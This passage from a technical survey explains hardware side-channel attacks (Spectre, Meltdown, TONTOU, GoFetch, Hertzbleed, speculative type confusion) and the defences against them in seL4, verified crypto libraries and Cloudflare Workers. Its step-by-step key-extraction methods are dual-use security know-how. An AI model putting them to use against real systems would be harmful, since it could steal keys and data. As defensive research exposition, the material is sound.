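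The two loads after the check form a gadget, a fragment of the victim's own code that reveals data when it runs speculatively. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan) describes two common ways to prevent this. A programmer can place a barrier after the check, such as the lfence instruction on x86, which makes later instructions wait until the processor knows the result. Alternatively, the code can mask the index by calculating a number whose bits are all ones if i is in bounds and all zeros if it isn't, then combining that number with i. An out-of-bounds index then becomes 0, even on the wrong path.

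Both methods require someone to find the gadgets, and putting barriers at every check would slow programs down. The kernel can't do this work for the programs it runs. In Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis*, a statement written soon after the disclosure, seL4's developers told users that they would have to add barriers to their own programs.

### Spectre variant 2: a mispredicted jump target

A conditional branch has two possible destinations, but an indirect branch takes its destination from a register or from memory, as in a call through a function pointer or a return from a function, so the processor has to predict a whole address. It uses the branch target and branch history buffers described earlier and a return stack buffer, which stores the addresses functions should return to.

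In Spectre variant 2, or branch target injection, the attacker trains these structures so that the victim's branch speculatively jumps to a gadget of the attacker's choice. In the original attack, the training ran in a separate program, which works because the predictor identifies a branch by only part of its address. Wiebing and Giuffrida (2025) found in *Training Solo* that Intel's recent Golden Cove core ignores address bits above the lowest 24 when it looks up a destination, so two branches exactly 16 MiB apart can share an entry.

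Variant 2 gives an attacker more freedom than variant 1, because the gadget doesn't have to follow a bounds check and can be almost anywhere in the victim's code. A proof about the binary doesn't prevent the attack, because it establishes only where each jump ends up, and the processor does end up there after correcting its guess.

seL4 offers fewer targets than most kernels. Its C code contains no function pointers, because the developers wrote it in a subset of C that they could reason about formally. Trustworthy Systems calls the resulting protection "entirely coincidental". It is also partial, since functions still return, and a compiler may translate a switch statement into an indirect jump.

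### Meltdown and seL4

In Meltdown, the attacker's own code performs the forbidden read, whereas in both variants of Spectre the victim's code performs it with the victim's permissions. Operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory mapped in every process's address space to make entering the kernel faster. The page tables marked that memory as accessible only in privileged mode, so a user program that tried to read it received an exception. On the affected processors, the load passed the data to later instructions before the exception took effect, and those instructions could leave a trace in the cache, as in variant 1. The attacker therefore needed no gadget in the kernel.

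Trustworthy Systems said that Meltdown affected seL4. The developers responded by unmapping most of the kernel while user programs run, so a premature load from user mode has no kernel secrets to fetch. Only a small fixed part stays mapped, called the SKIM window (for "Static Kernel Image with Microstate"), which contains what the processor needs to enter and leave the kernel. After entry, the kernel switches to its full page tables. The developers shipped this for x86-64 in seL4 9.0.0 (2018), three months after the disclosure, with a build option to leave it out on hardware without the flaw.

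They reported that the patch had, in principle, "surprisingly little effect on the kernel's formal modeling". But they expected it to slow seL4 more than it would slow a conventional kernel, because a microkernel switches address spaces more often and the patch adds further switches.

The processors affected by Meltdown were mainly Intel's, and seL4 has no confidentiality proof for x86-64, so Meltdown did not refute any theorem about seL4 on these machines. A kernel's exposure depended on its memory layout. Lange (2018), in *L4Re and Meltdown / Spectre attacks*, reported that the related microkernel Fiasco.OC was vulnerable because it too was mapped into every task, although it mapped little memory beyond what it needed for its own data. The developers of Muen, a small kernel that only separates programs from each other, concluded that theirs was not vulnerable. Muen uses the processor's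 virtualisation hardware, which changes the memory layout on every transition, so it never relied on the permission bit that Meltdown bypassed. A Linux system running on top of Muen still needed its own patch.

Version 9.0.0 also protected the seL4 kernel against Spectre on x86 by default, but it did not stop user programs from attacking each other. To prevent that, system builders have to turn on two further options, which clear the indirect branch predictor and the return stack buffer at each switch between programs. Trustworthy Systems described the overhead of clearing the predictor on x86 as very high.

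In a reply about these flaws on the seL4 mailing list, Gernot Heiser (2020) wrote that "verification has to assume sane behaviour of the hardware". He regarded the patches as workarounds for individual attacks and time protection as the principled solution.

### Why the hardware fix covered only Meltdown

The page tables already marked the address as unreadable by the program, so to prevent Meltdown, new processors only had to enforce that restriction before passing the data on. MIT CSAIL's *Frequently Asked Questions for Lipp et al.'s "Meltdown"*, written for a course, says that recent Intel processors are not vulnerable and that AMD's are believed never to have been. Many older Intel processors still depend on software that unmaps the kernel.

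With Spectre variant 1, the processor has nothing comparable to check, because the kernel is allowed to read k and the ISA doesn't mark the comparison of i with length as a security check. A processor could avoid all speculative reads, but it would lose much of the speed that speculation provides. Vendors have therefore left the defense against variant 1 largely to programmers and compilers.

Variant 2 is easier to address in hardware, because the processor can control which code influences a prediction. The defences fall into three groups.

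- **Replacing the branch.** Google's retpoline turns each indirect jump into a return and first fills the return stack buffer with a harmless prediction.
- **Isolating the predictor.** Intel's eIBRS is meant to prevent branches that run in user mode from steering predictions in the kernel. Newer Intel processors also try to isolate the branch history.
- **Flushing.** A barrier called IBPB discards indirect predictions when the system switches between processes or virtual machines. Short code sequences can clear the branch history on entry to the kernel.

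The most robust option is to stop predicting indirect branches in the kernel. Wiebing and Giuffrida found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 come close to this. AMD's counterpart to eIBRS still fetches code from the predicted address but never executed it in their tests. Intel offers a control, off by default, that disables indirect branch prediction altogether.

These problems affect RISC-V as well as x86 and Arm. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) assessed all commercially available RISC-V processors that reorder instructions (the SiFive P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920) and found them vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. The Linux kernel had no Spectre defences for these processors. This matters for seL4 because much of its recent verification work targets RISC-V.

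### Isolation with the wrong label

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around predictor isolation. *Branch History Injection* (Barberis, Frigo and colleagues, 2022) showed that Intel's hardware kept user and kernel destinations apart but let both share the branch history. A user program could manipulate the history so that a kernel branch selected the wrong kernel destination. The paper's exploit read kernel memory at 160 bytes per second. Intel responded with ways to clear or isolate the history.

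Isolation also relies on a more basic assumption, that the predictor records the correct privilege level with each prediction. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi broke this assumption in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025). They observed that predictors receive a branch's outcome and the current privilege level asynchronously, and that the two can get out of step. On Intel processors, unprivileged code could therefore create predictions that the hardware recorded as privileged, and the kernel then used them.

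Fletch's *Branch Privilege Injection (CVE-2024-45332)*, a security company's summary, reports that the flaw affects Intel processors from the ninth generation onwards and leaks data at 5.6 KiB per second on a Raptor Lake processor. Intel released new microcode, which slowed Alder Lake processors by up to 2.7%. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerability mitigations circumvented*, an attack could also start inside a virtual machine and expose the hypervisor's data.

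This was an implementation error that Intel could correct without changing the idea behind isolation. Training Solo, published the same year, is a more serious problem for that idea.

### A kernel that trains itself

Wiebing and Giuffrida assumed perfect isolation, where no user branch can influence a kernel prediction. Even then, branches in the kernel can influence each other, so an attacker only has to get the kernel to execute a suitable training branch. The two researchers call this self-training.

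Linux makes this kind of attack practical because it lets any user install small filter programs in the kernel. Browsers and container systems use these filters to restrict system calls. The filters are too limited to contain a gadget, but the kernel translates their conditions into real branches, and the attacker chooses the conditions. In one attack, the filter builds a branch history that matches the history at a different kernel branch. Because the histories match, the predictor supplies the wrong destination. This attack worked on Intel's Tiger Lake and Lunar Lake processors and leaked 1.7 KB per second.

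Another attack uses a flaw that Intel calls Indirect Target Selection. On Comet Lake and Rocket Lake processors, a direct branch, whose destination is fixed in the code, could supply the prediction for an indirect one. An exploit of this flaw leaked 15 and 17 KB per second on the two chips, and took a minute on average to find and read the hash of the administrator's password.

The study covered nine processors, seven from Intel and two from AMD. It also found outright failures of isolation. IBPB left some direct-branch predictions in place, which allowed attacks between processes and between virtual machines that IBPB should have prevented. On Comet Lake, a virtual machine could influence branches in the hypervisor, and a test program with a planted gadget leaked hypervisor memory at 8.5 KB per second.

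Intel issued microcode updates, introduced a branch-history barrier instruction, and recommended moving vulnerable branches to addresses where the flaw doesn't apply. Arm confirmed that the history-based attack also affected its processors. AMD said its existing defences were sufficient, which fits the finding that its recent chips don't execute predicted indirect branches in the kernel.

Training Solo also weakens a claim in the seL4 developers' 2018 statement. Trustworthy Systems wrote that variant 2 could not have worked if Intel had partitioned its branch prediction history. Partitioning would stop a different program from training the predictor, but it would not stop the kernel's own branches from training it. Time protection has a similar gap because it resets the predictor only when the system switches domains. A program attacking the kernel can train the predictor, trigger the misprediction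 and read the cache before the next switch. The planned proof that seL4 touches only a domain's permitted addresses would cover only the instructions the kernel completes, so a speculative load could still access other addresses. The published exploits don't transfer directly to seL4, because it has no user-installed filters and few indirect branches.

### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

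Most variant 2 defences make the predictor safe some time before the protected branch uses it, and rely on nothing harmful happening in between. Trujillo and Yan, at MIT, attacked this assumption and named their attack TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use".

The main target was Safe RET, which Linux uses on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors to defend against Inception, an earlier attack that planted false addresses in the return stack buffer. Safe RET routes every kernel return through a short sequence that puts a harmless address on top of this buffer just before the return. This leaves a gap of two instructions, which occupy six bytes on Zen 2.

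An interrupt can occur between almost any two instructions, for example when a timer expires, and ordinary programs may set timers. If the timer expires inside the Safe RET sequence, the processor runs the kernel's interrupt handler, and the attacker uses Inception to corrupt the return stack buffer while the handler runs. When the handler finishes, the return in the sequence uses the corrupted prediction. Trujillo and Yan made the timer more likely to expire inside the sequence by pushing the two instructions out of the cache, so that they took longer to execute.

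The table covers the four processors tested. It gives the best rate at which a timer interrupt landed in a chosen system call and, from a separate test, the average rate at which the kernel then speculatively ran the gadget.

| Processor | Defence | Interrupt during system call | Gadget ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Clearing branch history in software | 11% | 0.037% |
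| Intel Arrow Lake | Isolating branch history in hardware | 45% | 0.22% |
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 97% | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | 99% | 0% |

For these tests they put the gadgets in their own kernel module, and on Intel they also lengthened the gap. The result for Zen 4 was probably zero because Inception corrupts only part of the return stack buffer on that chip and misses the top entry, not because Safe RET works better there. Trujillo and Yan cite later research that found a way to corrupt the whole buffer under certain conditions.

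On Zen 2, a complete attack against a standard Linux kernel, using gadgets from the kernel's own code, read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. The attack first has to find where the kernel is in memory, because Linux randomises the location. This step succeeded in all ten attempts and took about nine minutes.

They also searched memory for /etc/shadow, the file that holds the password hashes. The search took 18 minutes on average and found the file's location in five of ten attempts. The attack would then have to read the file's contents at the rate above. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take about six seconds, and reading a gigabyte would take almost six years. The fastest Training Solo exploit would need about 16 hours for the gigabyte.

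AMD chose to fix the problem in software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two AMD engineers wrote a Linux patch dated 2 June. If an interrupt arrives during the Safe RET sequence, the kernel now adjusts the registers as though the sequence had finished and no longer executes the vulnerable return. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the issue to the way Linux implements the defence.

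Intel plans no new defence, and its *TONTOU* (2026) says existing guidance covers the behaviour. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings don't stop the attack. They add that clearing the branch history again after each interrupt, the obvious fix on older Intel chips, would probably help the attacker by making the history more predictable. Arm classed the technique as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against.

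### Whether the conditions are a defence

Intel told Trujillo and Yan that practical exploitability "depends on many factors", and said in its announcement that it has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. On Intel, the gadget does have to begin at an address that the kernel itself jumps to, and the attacker has to control the right registers when the misprediction occurs. Nobody has published a complete TONTOU attack on an Intel chip.

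Such conditions did protect one system from an attack described in Training Solo. The attack needs two particular kernel branches to have matching addresses, and Wiebing and Giuffrida found no usable pair in their own kernel. They estimated the chance of such a pair at 0.14% for a given kernel build on Comet Lake and at 0.04% or less on most newer designs. The vendors recommended no extra defence against the attack, which seems reasonable for a single machine. But an attacker who could choose from thousands of differently configured machines would probably find a vulnerable one.

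The low rates in the TONTOU table offer limited protection. At 0.037%, the gadget runs about once in 2,700 attempts, and a program can make thousands of system calls in a second. The requirements for gadgets and registers also offer limited protection, since Trujillo and Yan name a version of Linux in which earlier researchers had found both. Attacks that seem infeasible can later prove practical, as Branch History Injection did. It was first thought to require users to load their own programs into the kernel through a facility called eBPF, which Linux then disabled for ordinary users. Researchers later exploited it without eBPF.

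Severity ratings are weak evidence of how serious these flaws are. Red Hat's *Bug 2508363 (CVE-2026-68480)* (2026) rates the AMD flaw as high. Intel's *Guidance for System Administrators to Mitigate Transient Execution Side Channel Issues* rates Meltdown and both variants of Spectre as medium, although Meltdown led developers to restructure the memory layout of every major operating system. The absence of observed attacks is also weak evidence, because ordinary system logs don't record speculative reads.

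The most important requirement, shared by all these attacks, is that the attacker can already run code on the machine. On a personal laptop, such an attacker usually has easier ways to steal data, so the vendors' view is sensible. But an operator who uses a kernel to confine untrusted code meets that requirement from the start, and the code may have days to repeat an attack. That operator has good reason to accept the slowdown from stronger settings, such as disabling indirect prediction in the kernel, or to keep valuable secrets off the machine.

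## Verified cryptographic code and the limits of its leakage model

Timing attacks usually target encryption keys because they are short and valuable. Developers of cryptographic libraries protect keys with constant-time code, and some libraries have machine-checked proofs that their code follows the constant-time rules. Such a proof relies on a leakage model, a stated list of what an observer can learn from a program's execution. The key-recovery attacks in this section targeted ordinary constant-time code rather than verified libraries. Most of them used effects missing from the list, so a proof would not have stopped them. The exception used a branch that a compiler had added, which a proof would have caught only if it covered the compiled code and not just the source.

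### Equal traces for any two secrets

In the standard leakage model, the observer sees the direction of every branch and the address of every memory access. Write trace(P, s) for this sequence when program P runs from state s. P is constant-time if, for any two starting states s and t that differ only in their secrets,

trace(P, s) = trace(P, t)

This is noninterference with the trace as obs. Despite the name, the running time may depend on public data such as message length.

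Take a service that checks a four-byte access code. Here are two ways to write the check:

```
check1(secret, guess):
    for j = 0 to 3:
        if secret[j] != guess[j]: return 0
    return 1

check2(secret, guess):
    d := 0
    for j = 0 to 3:
        d := d OR (secret[j] XOR guess[j])
    return (d == 0)        // computed without a branch
```

Suppose the guess is 7, 5, 0, 0. If the secret is 7, 3, 9, 1, check1 stops at the second byte. If the secret is 7, 5, 9, 1, it stops at the third. check1 returns 0 both times, but the second trace is longer. An attacker who can see the difference can find the secret one byte at a time, in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion). check2 reads all the bytes in the same order whatever they contain, so its trace is the same for every secret.

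HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, uses types to prevent code from branching on secrets or using them as array indices. Its developers write it in F*, a programming language with a proof checker, and give secret numbers a type that allows arithmetic but neither of those operations. Code that breaks this rule fails the type check, and a tool translates code that passes into C. EverCrypt combines HACL*'s C code with separately verified assembly code and chooses a version that suits the processor. Jasmin, a language close to assembly, has its own compiler and a checker that tracks which values depend on secrets. The checker rejects a program that uses one of them in a branch condition or a memory address.

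Equal traces are a sensible goal because cache contents depend on the addresses that programs access. Campo (2016), in *Formally Verified Countermeasures Against Cache Based Attacks in Virtualization Platforms*, proved for an idealised hypervisor that constant-time programs leak nothing through the cache to other virtual machines. The proof also covers programs that are not constant-time, such as those that use secrets to look up table entries, if they correctly keep these accesses within a small private part of the cache.

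### Compilers that put the branch back

A compiler that only has to preserve results could turn check2 into check1, and real compilers do make changes of this kind. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six processor architectures, then compared each binary's traces under different keys. Of 5,716 binaries, 429 had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 had at least one memory access that did.

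HACL* was among the affected libraries. Its code for P-256, a common elliptic curve, chooses between two numbers x and y with a mask m, which is either all ones or all zeros:

r = (y AND m) OR (x AND NOT m)

LLVM recognised this as a choice between two values. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86, versions 13 to 15 replaced it with branches at every optimisation level except the lowest. On 32-bit Arm, two of these versions sometimes produced code that calculated the address of the chosen number and read only that number. The proof about the source code remained valid.

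Schneider and colleagues did not try to extract keys from these binaries. They found fewer problems on x86-64 and 64-bit Arm, although the BearSSL library leaked on both. Turning optimisation off isn't a reliable fix, because GCC still added branches to one library on two architectures. The developers acknowledged the findings, and two had supplied fixes by publication.

A similar leak proved exploitable in Kyber, a key-exchange scheme designed to resist quantum computers and standardised as ML-KEM. *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* disclosed that Clang, LLVM's C compiler, turned a protected step in the reference code into a secret-dependent branch under several common settings. An attack program running on the same laptop recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in about ten minutes by timing whole decryption operations. The maintainers changed the source code. The US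 National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-36405* (2024) warns that choosing different compiler options may not be a reliable workaround.

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and maintainers have since fixed the Kyber flaw and some of the others. The underlying problem remains, because ordinary compilers still don't guarantee that they preserve traces. In Schneider and colleagues' data, newer compilers introduced more leaks than older ones, so a library that passes leakage tests today may fail them after a compiler upgrade.

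The dependable fix is to verify the code that actually runs. Jasmin's guarantees extend to the assembly it generates, and Campo's analysis works on a form of the program just above x86 assembly. The binary proof for seL4 doesn't provide this protection because it compares results, not traces. Verification at this level has to cover each architecture separately, and Schneider and colleagues report that distributors rarely use the special compilers that preserve constant-time behaviour. Such verification also doesn't change which observations the leakage model covers, so the remaining leaks in this section affect verified binaries too.

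### Adding mispredicted paths to the trace

To catch Spectre leaks, the trace must also include the instructions that a processor runs after a wrong guess. *High-Assurance Cryptography in the Spectre Era* (Barthe, Cauligi and colleagues, 2021) adds these instructions to Jasmin's model and lets the attacker control the processor's guesses. The attacker chooses which way execution continues at each branch, can make a load return an older value that the program has already overwritten, and decides when the processor detects a wrong guess and rolls back. A program is speculative constant-time if, for every sequence of these choices, the extended trace is the same for any two secrets. This definition covers every guess a branch predictor could make, so it doesn't require a model of a particular predictor.

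The rule about older values covers an attack called speculative store bypass. Suppose a function writes a secret to a memory location, overwrites it with a public number, then reads the location and uses the result as an array index. In a correct execution, the index is public. But the processor may perform the read before the second write takes effect, and the secret then determines which cache line the array access loads.

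To verify a program, the tool first checks that no load goes out of bounds, even after a wrong guess, and then that no secret influences the trace. Where a check fails, programmers add speculation barriers, or fences. Barthe and colleagues cite an experiment in which fences around the conditional jumps in the main loop of SHA-256, a hash function, reduced performance by nearly 60%. They added fences only where the proof needed them, and produced verified versions of ChaCha20 and Poly1305, two algorithms that protect web traffic, with a slowdown they call "relatively modest". Versions that used vector instructions slowed down less because extra registers reduced the number of memory accesses that needed protection.

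A type system can do the same job by labelling each value as public or secret and restricting where secrets may go. The earlier tool Blade works this way but treats every unchecked load as secret. Barthe and colleagues' analysis accepts loads that can only reach public data, so it requires fewer unnecessary fences.

The leakage model covers bounds-check bypass and speculative store bypass but not Spectre variant 2. It assumes that an attacker can't make the processor jump to arbitrary code, so the processor and kernel have to prevent that. The Training Solo attacks of 2025 showed that this protection can fail between processes on some Intel chips.

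### Instructions and clock speeds that depend on data

A trace records which instructions run but not how long each one takes. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) points out that on Arm's Cortex-M3, a small processor for embedded devices, the time taken by the multiplication instruction UMUL depends on the numbers it multiplies. Two runs can therefore have the same trace but different running times. Careful programmers keep secrets out of such instructions, but they need to know which instructions have variable timing on each chip, and the ISA doesn't specify this.

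Hertzbleed, published in 2022, showed that a program's running time can depend on secrets even if every instruction takes a fixed number of clock cycles. Modern processors lower their clock frequency when they use too much power. Power consumption depends partly on the data being processed, for example on how many bits are 1, so the same number of cycles can take longer with one secret than with another.

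Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *Hertzbleed*, used this effect to attack SIKE, a proposed key-exchange scheme for resisting quantum computers. They sent specially constructed ciphertexts that, for one value of a key bit, made most of the remaining calculation operate on zeros, which uses less power and so finishes sooner. Because a single key bit affected thousands of operations, the timing difference was large enough to measure over a network. Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022) reports that an unoptimised version of the attack recovered the full key from Cloudflare's implementation in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89.

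Both companies changed their code, which reduced performance by 5% and 11%. The fix in Microsoft's library rejects the malformed inputs. Intel called the attack impractical outside a laboratory, and according to Dark Reading's *'Hertzbleed' Side-Channel Attack Threatens Cryptographic Keys for Servers*, neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode fix. They advised developers to protect their software, for instance by masking, which combines secrets with random numbers during the calculation.

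Intel was too dismissive of an attack that recovered keys remotely from two companies' libraries, but SIKE was unusually exposed because an attacker could force it into long runs of zeros. Mathematicians have since broken SIKE for unrelated reasons, so that attack no longer matters, but the effect it exploited still does. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes Hertzbleed as hard to exploit because its measurements are coarse. It also covers a later frequency attack that recovered hints about intermediate values in lattice-based key exchange, the family that includes ML-KEM.

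### GoFetch: data that the processor treats as addresses

Traditional prefetchers predict the next address a program will use from the addresses it has already used. In constant-time code, those addresses don't depend on secrets. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the data. Apple's version searches each line that enters the first-level cache for values that look like addresses and loads the memory they point to. The prefetcher treats a 64-bit value as an address if the value points into the same 4 GiB region where it is stored.

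In 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *GoFetch*, showed how to extract keys this way. Suppose a program stores

y = k XOR x

where k is secret and the attacker supplies x. The attacker picks an address a, guesses k, and sends x = a XOR guess. If the guess is right, y equals a, and the prefetcher loads the line at that address. The attacker detects this with Prime+Probe. The program's own branches and memory accesses are the same whether the guess is right or wrong. Constant-time rules don't prevent the leak because, as *A Scheduling-Aware Defense Against Prefetching-Based Side-Channel Attacks* (2024) explains, they don't constrain intermediate values.

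The attacks on real cryptography test a small part of the key at a time, because guessing all of k at once would be infeasible. An RSA private key contains a secret prime p, and decryption in the Go language's library begins by calculating c mod p, where c is the ciphertext. The attacker sends a c with a pointer in its lowest bits. If c is less than p, then c mod p equals c, so the pointer remains and the prefetcher follows it. If c is at least p, the result is a different number that almost certainly contains no such pointer. The attacker therefore learns whether c is less than p. The attacker finds each further bit of p by setting the top bits of c to the part of p already known and the next bit to 1. Once the attacker has 560 of p's 1,024 bits, a known mathematical method recovers the rest.

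Chen and colleagues attacked four implementations on an Apple M1. The times below are averages over three runs.

| Target | Time on the victim's machine | Later computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go, RSA-2048 | 49 minutes | almost none |
| OpenSSL, 2048-bit Diffie-Hellman key exchange | 2.3 hours | almost none |
| Kyber-512 reference code | 59 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Cloudflare's CIRCL, Dilithium-2 signatures | 10 hours | about 5 hours |

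The Dilithium attack also needed four billion signatures, which the attacker collected beforehand and the table doesn't count. In all four attacks, the attacker ran an ordinary program on the same machine and could send inputs to the victim.

Apple was investigating the report when the study appeared. The Go team rated the problem as low severity, and OpenSSL replied that attacks from the same machine were outside its threat model. The Kyber and Dilithium developers agreed that running the code on the M1's efficiency cores, where the prefetcher is inactive, could help in the short term, but said the long-term solution had to come from hardware.

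Intel's Raptor Lake processors have a similar prefetcher, but it is harder to activate, and the original GoFetch attacks did not work on it. The *GoFetch* website reports that in December 2024 the team found new ways to leak data through it. The newer attack can't train the prefetcher from another process, so it mainly threatens software that runs untrusted code inside its own process. *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) lists Arm, as well as Apple and Intel, among the makers whose processors include such prefetchers.

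### Data-independent timing modes

Some Arm and Intel processors have a setting that keeps the running time of certain instructions from depending on their data. Arm calls it data-independent timing (DIT), and Intel calls it data operand independent timing (DOIT). These settings address the kind of variation seen in UMUL, and on some chips they also turn off the data-dependent prefetcher. Chen and colleagues found that DIT turns it off on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2. An independent developer later found another control for the two older chips, but macOS didn't support it as of April 2024.

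These modes don't address Hertzbleed, because a fixed number of cycles still takes longer at a lower clock frequency. They also don't stop a processor from speculating past a bounds check.

Apple and Intel recommend enabling their modes only during security-critical operations, to limit the loss of speed. Sprengers and colleagues show that this leaves secrets exposed to the prefetcher at other times. After a program has finished with a key and turned the mode off, the key may still be in memory. If the program then reads a public value from the same 64-byte cache line, the prefetcher may examine the key as well. The processor can also load a secret into the cache after a wrong guess, and the prefetcher then reveals it. The Spectre gadget in the previous section needed two loads, but with this prefetcher the first is enough. Finally, a prefetcher can load a secret that the program never requested,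 and a data-dependent prefetcher then examines it.

They added models of the Apple and Intel prefetchers and two academic designs to Proteus, a RISC-V research processor, and demonstrated these leaks on it. Keeping the prefetcher off the whole time the program ran stopped all of these leaks but lost the prefetcher's performance benefit. Their alternative, SecDMP, lets software mark the regions of memory that hold secrets and makes the prefetcher ignore data from them. It increased chip area by 0.5% and slowed the benchmarks by 0.36% on average and 3.3% at most.

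Sprengers and colleagues proved that a processor with SecDMP leaks no more than the same processor without a data-dependent prefetcher. The guarantee applies only to secrets that the programmer has marked correctly, and SecDMP leaves all other channels unchanged. Their formal model of Apple's prefetcher also omits one behaviour that Chen and colleagues observed, because nobody outside Apple knows what causes it.

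### How far a longer list can go

A proof against side channels covers only the observations it lists, but adding more observations doesn't always help. Barthe and colleagues could add mispredicted paths because it is practical to write cryptographic code that doesn't leak through them. The Apple prefetcher, however, reacts to the values themselves. If obs contained every value in memory, any program that stored a key would fail the test.

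Masking avoids this by storing secrets combined with fresh random numbers, so that the stored values reveal nothing on their own. It can protect against both GoFetch and Hertzbleed, but it requires changing each algorithm and slows some of them considerably. The alternative is a processor with a guarantee that it will not leak certain data, which proofs about the software can then assume.

Until such processors are available, the choice of library depends on who might attack it. OpenSSL's exclusion of local attackers is reasonable for a server that runs only its owner's code. Hertzbleed is the only attack in this section that anyone has carried out over a network. If the server also runs untrusted code, keeping the keys on a separate machine would prevent all the local attacks described here, including those that no current proof covers.

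## Sandboxes that run untrusted code inside one process or kernel

Some operators load untrusted code into the same process as other people's data, or into the kernel, and rely on software checks to keep them apart. These sandboxes start faster and use less memory than a separate process or machine for each program, but speculative execution threatens them more than any other kind of sandbox. The secret is already in the attacker's address space, so the page tables permit the read and only the sandbox's own checks forbid it. The attacker also writes the code that runs, so they don't need to search the victim's code for a gadget.

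JavaScript engines such as Chrome's V8 can hold many isolates in one process. An isolate is an instance of the engine with its own heap, the memory for a program's objects, and JavaScript gives a program no way to refer to an object in another isolate's heap. WebAssembly is a bytecode format for compiled programs. Each program addresses its own block of memory by index, and the compiler that produces the machine code must ensure that the index stays inside the block. Linux runs small programs inside the kernel in a bytecode called BPF. Before they run, a component called the verifier rejects any that might access memory improperly.

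All of these systems normally use a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates programs into machine code at run time. An attacker can therefore influence the machine code in the shared address space as well as the data.

### Speculative type confusion

In the earlier function g, the processor speculated past a bounds check. It can also speculate past any other condition that protects a memory access, including a check on the type of a variable's value. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Kirzner and Morrison, 2021) studies what happens when a misprediction makes code run with a value of the wrong type, such as an ordinary number in place of a pointer.

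Here is a simplified program of the kind that the BPF verifier has to judge:

```
h(r, n):                     // the attacker chooses n
    x := valid_pointer
    if r == 0:
        x := n               // x now holds a plain number
    if r == 1:
        v := memory[x]
        w := table[64 * v]
    return 0
```

The verifier tracks the type of x along each path through the program.

| Path | Does x := n run? | Does the read through x run? | What x holds at the read |
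| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r is 0 | yes | no | no read takes place |
| r is 1 | no | yes | a valid pointer |
| r is anything else | no | no | no read takes place |
| The processor guesses that both checks pass | yes | yes | a number the attacker chose |

No value of r passes both checks, so the first three rows cover every path in the ISA model, and the verifier correctly accepts h. But the processor predicts each branch separately, and if r is still loading from main memory, it can predict that both checks pass. It then reads address n and leaves a trace of the byte there. Kernels typically map all of the machine's physical memory, so n can point to data belonging to any process.

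Masking an array index doesn't prevent this, because x isn't an index. Kirzner and Morrison point out that the defences in compilers and kernels target the bounds-check pattern. A compiler can also create the problem in code that looks harmless. In their example, a system call keeps a pointer in a register. The compiler reuses that register for an attacker's number in the code for one command, while the code for another command reads through the pointer. If the processor predicts that both commands match, it reads from the attacker's address, even though the source code shows no sign that the two values could be mixed up.

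Linux developers changed the verifier in 2021 so that it also follows paths that only a mispredicted conditional branch can produce. This works for h, but the verifier still assumes that execution enters a program at its beginning.

### The attacks on Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' JavaScript on servers close to their users. According to Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, tens of thousands of customers can share one process. Giving each customer a separate process would slow both startup and switching between customers. But an attacker who can read arbitrary memory in a shared process could obtain the passwords and keys of every customer in it.

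Cloudflare therefore made it hard for programs to measure time. A Worker's clock advances only when the Worker performs input or output. Workers can't start a second thread to act as a counter, and they can't share memory with each other.

In 2021, researchers from Cloudflare and academia built a Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers that used requests to another machine as a clock. The signal was so weak that they repeated the speculative read 250,000 times for each bit. The attack leaked 120 bits per hour, so leaking a 256-bit key would have taken more than two hours. They tested it only on a local network and assumed that the attacker could get code running in the victim's process.

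Cloudflare responded with Dynamic Process Isolation, which monitors each script using the processor's counters for events such as mispredicted branches and cache misses. If a script's counts resemble those of an attack, the system moves the script to its own process. The designers assumed that an attack would be too slow to leak anything useful within 30 seconds, the limit on a Worker's processor time. An attacker could make the attack harder to detect, but only by slowing the leak to about one bit per hour.

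Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a team from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, later showed that this assumption was wrong. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, they leaked a login token from one Worker to another on Cloudflare's production servers. They owned both Workers, had planted the token themselves, and read no customer data. The attack reached 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate. At that speed, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds and leaking a gigabyte takes about 21 years.

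The researchers measured this rate while reading 128 bytes from a region that Linux maps into every process. They obtained the region's address through an internal debugging feature. Average accuracy over 100 runs was 99.16%. For the token, they report only that speed and accuracy were in line with this test. They worked at night on a single machine whose processors were 10 to 25% busy.

Those were favourable conditions, but an attacker could arrange similar ones. Schwarzl and Pedersen suggest using an Australian data centre during European business hours. A heavier load slows the attack but does not stop it. During 28 hours of measurements on the production system, the timing difference between a cached and an uncached read shrank when the servers were busy but never disappeared.

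### Why frozen clocks and detection were not enough

A program that can exchange messages with another computer can use that computer as a clock. Using a timing server about 1,200 km from the Worker, the researchers measured a delay of 0.1 milliseconds as 0.13 milliseconds at the median, with a standard deviation of 0.17 milliseconds. That standard deviation is tens of thousands of times larger than the difference in time between a cached and an uncached read, which is only a few nanoseconds.

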